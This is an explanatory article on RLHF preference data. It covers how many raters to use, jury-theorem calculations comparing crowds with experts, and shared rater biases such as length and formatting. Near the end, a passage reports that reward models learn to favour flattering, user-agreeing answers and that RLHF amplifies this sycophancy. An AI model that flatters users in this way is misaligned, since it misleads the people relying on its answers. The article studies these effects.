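# Do More Raters Give Better Preference Feedback? Crowd Size, Majority Vote and Expert Judgement

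## How preference labels are collected and why more raters are expected to help

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether a reply is helpful or a summary faithful. The people who judge the outputs are called raters, annotators, labellers or teachers, and language models now do some of the same work. Developers must decide how many raters to hire, which ones, and what to do when they disagree. Whether more raters give better feedback depends on what kind of mistakes they make and how the developer uses their labels. People usually expect more raters to help because the others' correct answers should outweigh one person's mistakes.

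### From two answers to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on replies from many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political offices change hands. The prompt and its two answers make up a preference pair. The rater picked GPT-4's answer, and that choice is the label, which doesn't record the rater's reason. Someone who follows South African politics and someone who likes longer answers would have produced the same label here, but they might disagree on another pair.

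One label does very little, so developers collect a great many. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published 64,832 comparisons of summaries. The labels go into training a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score. For each pair the reward model scores both answers, and the training algorithm adjusts it to shrink a penalty:

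penalty = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen answer already scores 2 points higher, the penalty is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13. The strongest corrections therefore come from labels that contradict the reward model's current scores. This helps when the reward model is wrong, but it also strengthens the effect of rater errors. If the rater had picked Zuma, the same calculation would have pushed the wrong answer's score up.

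In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Raters do not judge these answers one by one. Their influence reaches the finished system through whatever the reward model has picked up from the labels. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the labels directly, but the labels matter just as much there.)

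### A rater who sometimes errs

Suppose one answer really is better than the other by some amount Δ. The standard model of a fallible rater gives the probability p of picking the better answer as

p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

where β, the rater's rationality, measures how closely the choices follow the true difference in quality. Take Δ = 1. A rater with β = 0 is tossing a coin, since exp(0) = 1 and p = 1/2. With β = 0.5, exp(−0.5) is about 0.61 and p comes to 62%. With β = 4, exp(−4) is about 0.018 and p is 98%.

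| | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 82% |
| β = 4 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

As the left-hand column shows, when two answers are nearly equal in quality, even the rater with β = 4 picks the better one only six times in ten. Such pairs are common. One comparison that Stiennon and colleagues drew at random concerns a Reddit post by a dog owner who has found only one flea treatment that works, Comfortis, and worries about its side effects. One summary wrongly lists Comfortis among the treatments that fleas now resist, and the other states that nothing has worked. It is hard to say which is worse, and the researchers' agreement rates suggest that they often found such choices hard too. On the hardest comparisons, between two outputs of the same model, they agreed with one another about 65% of the time. On the easiest, they agreed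 about 80% of the time, rising to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) call this the dominant model for the safety training of language models, but acknowledge that it leaves out much of how people decide. Two of its omissions affect whether more raters help. First, it uses a single β for every subject, although Liu and colleagues point out that the same person may be much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others. Second, when β is zero or above, p never falls below 50%, so the model can represent a rater who is guessing but not one who is consistently misled.

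### What "more raters" can mean

Hiring more raters can mean collecting more labels for each pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using three human raters per pair and discarding any pair on which fewer than 70% of them agree. With three raters, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. A team that wants to keep the split pairs must combine three answers into one, and majority vote is the obvious choice. This raises the question of when three ordinary votes are better than one good rater. The two extra labels also use budget that could have gone to labelling two new pairs.

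Having more raters can also mean a larger pool of people with still only one label on each pair, which is closer to common practice. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. MultiPref, a later dataset, has four labels on every pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four at random for its experiments "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". With one label per pair, careful raters can't outvote careless ones, and the reward model is trained on the labels of both. Adding raters changes the average quality of the labels but still leaves each label unchecked, so what matters is whether some raters' labels should count for more and which pairs each rater should label.

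More raters can also mean raters from a wider population. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, describes the raters behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant as entirely US-based, 68% White, and about 80% aged 45 or younger. Another thousand raters with the same demographics would add labels but very few new points of view. Recruiting more widely would add new points of view, but some of the disagreement would then come from raters wanting different things, which a vote cannot correct because it isn't a mistake.

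### The case for asking more people

The main argument for using more raters is that their errors cancel. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe the underlying assumption that, for any pair of answers, there is a stable probability that people would prefer one to the other. Each label is a noisy sample of that probability, and with enough labels the noise averages away. They argue that it may not do so when working conditions push many raters the same way. The jury theorem formalises the idea for majority votes. Stiennon and colleagues provide some direct evidence. On comparisons that enough raters had shared, they found that the most common answer among three raters matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, against 72% for a single rater. This is a real gain, but it triples the labelling cost.

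Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the statisticians' survey, supports the same conclusion. It gives a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI raters has low noise and high bias. Averaging reduces noise but not bias, so if the rule is roughly right, adding raters should improve human labels.

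A larger pool also reduces the influence of any one rater's quirks. The trained system will probably share a rater's fondness for bullet points if that rater supplies all the labels, but probably not if they supply one in a hundred. Even in a large pool, though, a few raters can supply most of the labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic project just mentioned, Bai and colleagues (2022) invited US-based workers who held a "master" qualification on a crowdwork site, and found that roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data.

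The same project also found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are paid by the task, produced labels much faster than freelancers on Upwork, whom it could easily pay by the hour, though it was easier to encourage high-quality work on Upwork. Speed matters because, as Lambert explains, preference data works best when the outputs come from the model in training or a closely related one, and data that arrives before a team can use it often goes stale. If an expert labels slowly, the developers may have replaced the model by the time the labels are ready.

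Finally, more people bring more views and more varied prompts. Bai and colleagues hoped that this diversity, together with "the 'wisdom of the crowd'", would make their data about as valuable for the money as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset, but they did not measure this. The summarisation project found some support for the idea: attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help. However, those raters had been trained and given regular feedback, and the team had fired the weakest. The result therefore supports keeping imperfect labels from a group of decent raters, but it is much weaker evidence for accepting anyone as a rater. When Bai and colleagues tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce, their spot checks, which were not systematic, suggested considerably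 lower quality.

### Many raters, treated as one

Most training does not take into account who gave each label. Freedman and colleagues observe that almost all deployed systems assume a single human teacher with fixed noise, however many people took part, so every rater gets the same β in the formula. The penalty for training a reward model does not depend on who the rater was. Bai and colleagues asked raters how strongly they preferred an answer, but gave equal weight to every comparison they kept.

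The early projects had good reason to doubt the assumption. Freedman and colleagues report that raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in that work. The low end matches the summarisation project, where they agreed 77% of the time, and the high end matches Anthropic's, where they agreed about 63% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports agreement among the raters themselves, which was about 73%.

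These figures measure agreement, not error. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed among themselves only 73% of the time, slightly less often than the raters agreed with them. Two people who are each right 84% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²), so people can disagree fairly often and still judge fairly well. The figures do show, however, that people judging the same pairs do not act like a single consistent judge.

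Treating labels from different raters as one person's work can distort the reward model's scores. Suppose half the labels come from raters with β = 4 and half from people clicking at random. On pairs with a true difference of Δ = 1, the pooled labels favour the better answer 74% of the time, and the reward model fits a score gap of about 1.05. The good raters' labels alone would give a gap of 4. If the true difference doubles to Δ = 2, the good raters' labels alone would give a gap of 8, but the pooled labels favour the better answer 75% of the time and the fitted gap rises only to 1.10. The reward model still ranks the better answer higher, but it scores a large improvement almost the same as a modest one. The last stage of training relies on that difference when it weighs a higher score against the penalty for drifting. Choosing a different single β does not fix this. Freedman and colleagues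 cite a proof by Shirali and others that a rater with a single β cannot represent a mixture of different raters.

### How teams choose their raters

The two best-documented early projects took opposite approaches to screening raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. Bai and colleagues did not filter raters by the quality of their labels, except to ban a few whose data was very poor. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge it well, and writing was easier to check. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets this as treating raters as a source of evidence about what is helpful or harmless, so the developers did not need to define those terms first.

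Much less is public about current practice. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. Developers mostly buy the data from specialist companies. A smaller contract might be worth around $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with the buyer discarding more of the early batches than the later ones. Buyers have to book raters for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. A single human preference costs from about $1 to more than $10, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. At $1 to $10 per human label, labelling 100,000 pairs once costs $100,000 to $1 million, and labelling each pair three times costs $300,000 to $3 million.

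Money is also the main concern in the accounts that Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) gathered from ten researchers in late 2025 for *Data Annotation as Measurement*. The sample is small, and more of the ten worked on law or education than on general machine learning, so the accounts are better evidence of how people think about labelling in general than of how the big AI companies buy preference data. All ten had needed to choose among experts, crowdworkers, AI or some mixture, and this was by far the biggest decision in managing raters. They regarded experts as the gold standard, but seven said that cost, time or similar limits kept them from using experts regularly. Two had found that AI raters made fewer errors than people but that the errors were harder to explain, and two were trying to stop crowdworkers from secretly using a language model to do the work.

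Seven of the ten checked their labels by calculating how often their raters agreed. Four acknowledged that high agreement does not mean the labels are correct, but Harvey and colleagues found that teams aimed for it anyway, often because outsiders would not accept the data without it.

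## When a larger majority is more accurate, and when one expert is better

Teams that treat agreement among raters as a sign of a correct label are relying on an idea about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. His theorem gives conditions under which a majority vote between two options is right more often than any single voter and becomes more reliable as voters are added. Condorcet assumed that all voters were equally skilled. When their skill varies, a larger panel can do worse than a smaller one, so a developer considering adding cheap raters to an expert needs the version of the theorem for unequal voters.

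### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose n raters judge the same preference pair, with n odd so that they cannot tie. The theorem assumes that one output really is better, that every rater picks it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever more than half of the raters are right, so its accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways that can happen:

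P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 up to n

Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. With three raters at p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority's accuracy is therefore 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, a little better than one rater's 0.6.

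If p is above 1/2, P(n) rises towards 1 with each added pair of raters. If p is below 1/2, P(n) falls towards 0. At p = 0.4, a majority vote of three raters is right with probability 0.352, and a majority vote of 41 raters with probability 0.097. If p is exactly 1/2, panel size makes no difference.

Adding two raters to a panel that has already voted can change the result only if the two sides were one vote apart and both new raters vote for the losing side. In a vote that close, the other votes cancel in pairs and one rater's vote decides, so the majority is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. The new raters then correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p) × p² and overturn a right one with probability p × (1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p is above 1/2. At p = 0.6, the two probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, and the difference of 0.048 is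 the gain in accuracy from one rater to three.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the raters to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct votes settles near p. If p is 0.6, about 60% of the votes are correct, which is comfortably more than half.

Matching an expert with p = 0.9 takes 41 raters with p = 0.6, since a panel of 39 has an accuracy of 0.898 and a panel of 41 has 0.903. (A fortieth rater adds nothing if a coin toss settles ties.) Five raters are enough at p = 0.8 and nine at p = 0.7, but at p = 0.55 it takes more than 160. Halving the gap between p and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of raters needed.

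These accuracies apply to one pair, because p depends on Δ as well as β. At Δ = 1, the expert's 0.9 corresponds to a β of about 2.2, and the weaker rater's 0.6 to about 0.41. If the same people judge a pair with twice the quality difference, it takes 33 of the weaker raters to match the expert, and if the two outputs are almost equally good, it takes 47. The number of weaker raters needed therefore changes fairly little with the difficulty of the pair.

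All of these numbers assume independent errors, and real panels usually gain less. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three versions of an AI classifier that sorts speakers at city council meetings. The versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but all three versions used the same underlying model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that larger groups tend to be more reliable but that huge ones are not infallible, because people who never confer can still see the same misleading evidence.

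### When weaker raters outvote an expert

If a team already has the expert and adds two raters at p = 0.6, with all three votes counting equally, the new raters change the result only when both disagree with the expert. They overrule a correct expert with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and a mistaken one with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The panel's accuracy therefore drops from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.144 + 0.036 = 0.792. Adding two more such raters lowers it to 0.786.

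| Raters in all | All at p = 0.6, no expert | Expert plus raters at p = 0.6 | Expert plus coin-flippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.792 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.786 | 0.650 |
| 7 | 0.710 | 0.793 | 0.625 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.814 | 0.598 |
| 21 | 0.826 | 0.861 | 0.570 |
| 31 | 0.872 | 0.895 | 0.558 |
| 33 | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.556 |
| 41 | 0.903 | 0.920 | 0.550 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.532 |

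Accuracy in the third column falls to its lowest point at five raters, then rises slowly. It doesn't pass 0.9 again until there are 33 raters, the expert and 32 others. Until then, the team pays for extra labels and gets a less accurate result than the expert's label alone.

Adding raters first harms the panel and then helps it because of the same close votes as before. Two new raters with p = 0.6 are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, a ratio of 2.25 to 1. They improve the panel only if the one-vote majorities they might overturn have a lower ratio of right to wrong. The expert alone is right nine times for every mistake, so the first pair lowers accuracy a lot. In the panel of three, one-vote majorities are right 2.44 times for each time they are wrong, so the second pair lowers accuracy slightly. In the panel of five, the ratio falls to 2 to 1, so the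 third pair raises accuracy.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Karotkin and Paroush (2003) with the general result that accuracy can decline at first as a group grows, if the new voters are much less competent than the existing ones. Some groups therefore have a best size, past which more voters make the decision less accurate.

In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan give a simple test for whether adding two raters makes a majority vote more accurate. They assume that raters judge independently and that each does better than chance. A rater who is right with probability p gets a score of ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. They prove that two newcomers improve the majority if their scores add up to more than the best existing member's score. When the existing panel is one expert, newcomers help only if they pass this test. Two equally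 skilled newcomers therefore help an expert at 0.9 only if each of them is above 0.75. Two raters at 0.6 will improve a panel of any size whose best member is below about 0.69. In a larger panel, newcomers who fail the test may still help, as the third pair does in the table.

In the standard model of a rater, the log odds of a correct judgement are βΔ. The quality difference Δ is the same for everyone judging a pair, so it drops out of the comparison, and two newcomers pass the test if their βs add up to more than the best member's β. A team that knew its raters' βs could therefore decide whom to add without knowing how hard each pair was.

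Adding a second expert makes it harder for less accurate raters to outvote the experts. In an example from *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021), a majority vote of two experts (each correct with probability 0.9) and three other raters (each 0.6) is correct with probability 0.877. That is higher than the 0.786 for one expert and four such raters, but still lower than the 0.9 for one expert alone. A weighted vote can be more accurate than both the majority vote and the single expert.

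A team may not know which of its three labels came from the best rater. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, prove that if nobody in a group is worse than chance, its majority is at least as accurate as its average member. For the expert and two raters at 0.6, picking one of the three labels at random gives an accuracy of 0.70, and the majority gives 0.792. A team that can identify the expert would still get better accuracy by using the expert's label alone.

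Adding a rater who is more accurate than a panel's average member can also make its majority vote less accurate. In an example from Feld and Grofman, two people are always right and one guesses, so their majority is always right even though their average accuracy is only 0.83. Adding a fourth member with an accuracy of 0.9 lowers the majority's accuracy to 0.975 if ties are settled by a coin toss. When nobody is worse than chance, adding one rater who is more accurate than the panel's majority vote is certain to improve the panel, but few raters will be that accurate if the panel already votes well.

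### Raters who guess

Two raters who click at random (β = 0) overrule a correct expert with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and a mistaken one with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70. With four such raters, it falls to 0.65. As more are added, the accuracy in the last column of the table keeps falling and tends to 1/2.

When a panel has only one informed rater, that person's vote decides the result only if the guessers split evenly. Two guessers split evenly half the time, but 100 guessers do so only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, the guessers' majority decides the result, which is right half the time. The panel's accuracy is therefore 1/2 plus 0.4 times the probability of an even split, so it falls with every pair of guessers added.

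Under the standard model, a rater with low β is never worse than chance, but adding such raters to a small panel with an expert can still make the majority vote less accurate, because each of their votes counts as much as the expert's. In a large enough panel, weak raters more than make up for this, as long as each is slightly better than chance. Raters who only guess never improve the vote, however many there are.

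There is no sharp practical boundary between the two, though. A large enough group of raters at p = 0.51 would form an excellent majority, but it takes about 4,100 of them to match the expert. At the prices developers pay for human labels, even the 33-rater panel is too expensive for most pairs. Teams that collect three to five labels per pair are in the top rows of the table, where adding weak raters to a good one lowers accuracy the most.

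Guessers are less of a problem when informed raters join along with them. Ben-Yashar and Zahavi (2011), in *The Condorcet jury theorem and extension of the franchise*, study a group that grows by equal numbers of informed voters and coin-flippers whom nobody can tell apart, and show that a larger group is still more likely to be right. If each informed rater is right with probability 0.9, a majority vote of three informed raters and two guessers is right with probability 0.918, slightly better than one informed rater alone. Without the guessers, the three informed raters would reach 0.972, so a team that could screen out the guessers would still gain a lot.

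### How far above chance the average must stay

These examples raise the question of what a growing panel of unequal raters needs if its accuracy is to approach 1. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found the exact condition for independent raters. It concerns this ratio, where rater i has accuracy pᵢ:

R = (p₁ + … + pₙ − n/2) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ))

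The numerator of R is the number of correct votes the panel can expect beyond half. The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of correct votes, which is roughly how far chance will move that number. As raters join, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 if R grows without limit or if more than half of the panel never errs, and in no other case. In a large panel, R = 0 means an accuracy of about 0.5, R = 1.28 about 0.9, and R = 2.33 about 0.99. For the 41 raters at p = 0.6, R is 4.1/3.14, or 1.31, which gives an accuracy of 0.90 and agrees with the exact sum.

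When guessers join an expert, the expected lead stays at 0.4 while the chance variation keeps growing, so their ratio, R, shrinks towards 0. When raters with accuracy 0.6 join instead, the expected lead grows in proportion to their number, and the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. R falls at first, because two such raters add little to the expected lead and much more to the chance variation, but then it rises without limit.

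Adding raters can make a majority less accurate even when every rater is better than chance. Suppose a team recruits its best people first, and the nth recruit has an accuracy of 1/2 + 0.4/n. The first is at 0.9, the second at 0.7 and the tenth at 0.54. The majority's accuracy tends to 1/2, because the later recruits add almost no skill but a full share of noise. If skill declines more slowly, as 1/2 + 0.4/n^(1/4), the 10,000th recruit is the one at 0.54, and the majority's accuracy tends to 1. The panel's average accuracy falls towards 1/2 in both cases, but the majority's accuracy tends to 1 only if the average's margin above 1/2 shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

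The condition holds if the average accuracy settles above 1/2. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies this to panels of AI systems, and adds that the result at a given panel size can depend on the whole spread of accuracies as well as their average. Feld and Grofman show that three people with an average accuracy of two-thirds have a majority accuracy of 0.74 if they are equally good, and 1.0 if two are always right and the third is always wrong. They also show that a group of eleven with an average accuracy of 0.51 can have a majority accuracy of 0.48, but only because some members are worse than chance.

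Romaniega Sancho asks how likely the condition is to hold when the voters' accuracy is unknown, and treats each voter's accuracy as an independent draw from a distribution between 0 and 1. If the mean is above 1/2, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 with probability 1. If the mean is below 1/2, the majority almost surely ends up choosing the wrong option. If the mean is exactly 1/2, the theorem's conclusion fails with probability 1.

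Some panels whose average accuracy tends to 1/2 do become infallible as they grow, but random draws almost never produce one. The sum of the voters' edges over chance fluctuates by an amount proportional to √n, and the denominator of R grows at the same rate, so R does not tend to infinity. If every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely, R in a large panel is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2. The chance that the panel's accuracy exceeds 0.9 is then only about 3.5%, the same as the chance that it is below 0.1.

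Romaniega Sancho treats the symmetrical case as the reasonable starting point for someone with no evidence, and concludes that people who invoke the theorem should provide some evidence that the voters are competent. That conclusion is fair, but the probability of zero depends heavily on how one describes ignorance. It assumes that the mean is known to be exactly 1/2 and that one voter's accuracy carries no information about another's. Romaniega Sancho notes that if all voters had the same unknown accuracy, and every value were equally likely, the theorem would hold with probability 1/2. Someone who is unsure of the mean should give the theorem whatever probability they give to a mean above 1/2.

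The prospects are better for preference labels than in the symmetrical case, because the standard model rules out accuracies below 1/2. If a fixed share of the pool has some real skill, the mean accuracy is then above 1/2 and the favourable result applies. Stiennon and colleagues' raters showed such skill, agreeing with the researchers far more often than they would have by guessing. But that agreement is an average over many pairs, and the theorem applies to one pair at a time. A rater who is usually right can still be more likely wrong than right on a misleading pair. If this is true of most raters on the same pair, adding more of them makes a wrong majority verdict nearly certain.

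### Four non-experts to one expert

Long before RLHF, researchers in language processing tried to measure how many ordinary raters equal one expert. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to label text for five tasks that already had expert labels. They collected ten labels for every item, 21,690 in all, for $25.82. They concluded that on average four non-experts did as well as one expert, though this number comes from only one of the five tasks.

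In that task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions, each from 0 to 100, and for how positive or negative the headline was overall. Six experts had already scored the same headlines. The researchers measured how well a rater's scores correlated with the experts' scores, where 1 is a perfect match. A single expert's correlation with the other experts was about 0.60 on average, and a single worker's correlation with the experts was 0.43. Averaging the scores of four workers raised the correlation to 0.61, and averaging ten raised it to 0.69.

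The number of workers needed to match one expert averaged four but varied widely. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while the overall positive or negative score needed five, joy seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers scored below one expert (0.689 against 0.711).

This test averaged the raters' scores, so it does not directly measure how well a majority vote works. It also measured agreement with experts on a question that needs no specialist training, and the researchers chose tasks they thought non-experts could learn easily. The ratio depends on the gap in skill. Under the jury theorem, an expert who is right 90% of the time is about as accurate as a majority vote of between three and five raters who are each right 80% of the time, or of 41 who are each right 60% of the time. A ratio of four to one is to be expected when ordinary people are already nearly as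 good as the experts, and it offers little guidance on whether four crowdworkers can replace a programmer checking code.

Three of the other tasks did use majority votes. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". The majority vote of ten workers matched the reference labels 89.7% of the time. In earlier studies, experts agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such items. Ten independent raters, each right just under 70% of the time, would have produced a majority vote about as accurate as the workers'. In another task, workers judged which of two events came first. The majority matched the reference 94% of the time, but there was no expert figure to compare it with.

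The crowd did best at deciding whether "president" in each of 177 passages meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority disagreed with the reference label only once, over a sentence about the Egyptian president's plan to visit Libya. The reference label, "head of a company", was wrong, and nine of the ten workers rejected it. Expert labels also contain mistakes, which several careful non-experts can catch when the question is easy.

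Snow and colleagues also trained a simple system to predict the emotion scores of headlines from their words. In five of the seven categories, training on one worker's label per headline gave better results than training on one expert's. They suggested that each expert had a consistent personal bias, which the system learned, while the workers' labels came from several people whose biases partly cancelled. If so, a larger pool would help even with one label per item. The evidence is thin, however, because the system learned from only 100 headlines and its predictions were poor either way, with an average correlation of 0.14 for the workers' labels and 0.12 for the experts'.

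## Mistakes that many raters share

If all of Snow and colleagues' workers had shared a bias, hiring more workers like them would have reproduced it and made it look better supported. Errors cancel reliably only when they are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake doesn't change the chance that the next rater will make it too. Raters who read the same persuasive but wrong answer, under the same instructions and at the end of the same long shift, are unlikely to make independent errors.

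### The effective number of raters

Suppose each rater scores an answer and misses its true value by a random amount with variance v. The average of n independent scores then has an error with variance v/n. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n instead. A smaller panel of independent raters would do equally well, and its size is

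effective number of raters = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.2, three raters are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, ten to 3.6, and a hundred to 4.8. The equivalent number always stays below 1/ρ, which is five here. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. They chose 0.1 as an illustration because nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

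The formula describes how widely a panel's average varies, but not whether it is centered on the right value, which can matter more for a majority vote. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time on four fifths of the pairs, but only 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse answer looks better. Within each kind of pair, their errors are independent.

| Raters in the majority vote | Right on ordinary pairs | Right on misleading pairs | Right overall |
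|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 35.2% | 74.5% |
| 11 | 96.6% | 24.7% | 82.2% |
| 19 | 99.1% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 80.4% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Suppose each rater is right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. One rater then scores 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 68%. The majority vote of a very large panel scores 80%, because it is right on the ordinary pairs and wrong on all the misleading ones. The best panel has 19 raters, enough for the vote to be almost always right on the ordinary pairs while still getting some of the misleading ones right by chance. Larger panels get fewer of the misleading pairs right and improve very little on the ordinary ones.

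In this example, the correlation between two raters' errors across all the pairs is only about 0.09, so the formula gives a ceiling of about 11 effective raters. Eleven independent raters who were each right 68% of the time would have a majority accuracy of about 90%, compared with 80% in the example. A low average correlation can therefore hide a block of pairs on which the crowd is reliably wrong. The votes on those pairs split more narrowly, 60 to 40 instead of 75 to 25, but votes also split narrowly on pairs that are merely hard.

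### Length, tone and flattery

Length is the best-documented source of shared bias among raters, and it affects experts too. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked practising US lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. A single judgement favoured the better document 66.9% of the time. As the jury theorem predicts, pooling the judgements on each task improved on this, giving a ranking close to the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. However, the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons.

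The researchers therefore had the model write new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the better ones. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons, each matched to one they had made before. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If every pair had that lower rate, a majority of 101 independent lawyers would pick the better document only about one time in ten. Some of the drop may reflect sound judgement, since a longer document can contain more useful analysis. The size of the drop is also uncertain because there were so few lawyers, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 41 percentage points.

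In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the answers that won pairwise comparisons were longer than the losing ones, and that preference was negatively associated with safety-critical criteria. The length difference can be much smaller in general preference data. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight preference for length.

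Formatting seems to follow the same pattern. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular training collection. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to change little except their format, and preference models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time. People who judged such pairs mostly liked structure too, so part of this may be a real preference. On vague answers and needless jargon, though, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

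*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that speakers of every language tested rely too much on confidently worded answers, including wrong ones, though it measures trust in one answer rather than choice between two. There is less evidence about fluency. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, mentions only as possibilities that faster replies seem more fluent or reliable and that some voters don't read both answers.

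The findings on flattery conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts in personal relationships. Some participants read a reply to an invented dilemma, and others discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, people rated replies that took the user's side 9% higher in quality on average. Those replies also left them more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that people chose the flattering answer only about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Their raters read praise meant for somebody else, which may explain the difference. If so, hired raters are less swayed by flattery than users who rate replies to their own messages.

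*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a reward model can learn to score agreement above correction only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If raters tend to favour agreement on those pairs, the reward model will learn to favour it too, even if they judge all other pairs well.

### Unclear questions and instructions

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates labelling error into parts that come from the item, from the rater's lasting habits, and from temporary conditions such as tiredness or distraction. One example of a difficult item is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which could mean that either the bird or the cage talks. Asking more people averages out personal habits and passing distractions, provided these differ from person to person, but it doesn't remove errors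 caused by the item, because everyone reads the same ambiguous sentence.

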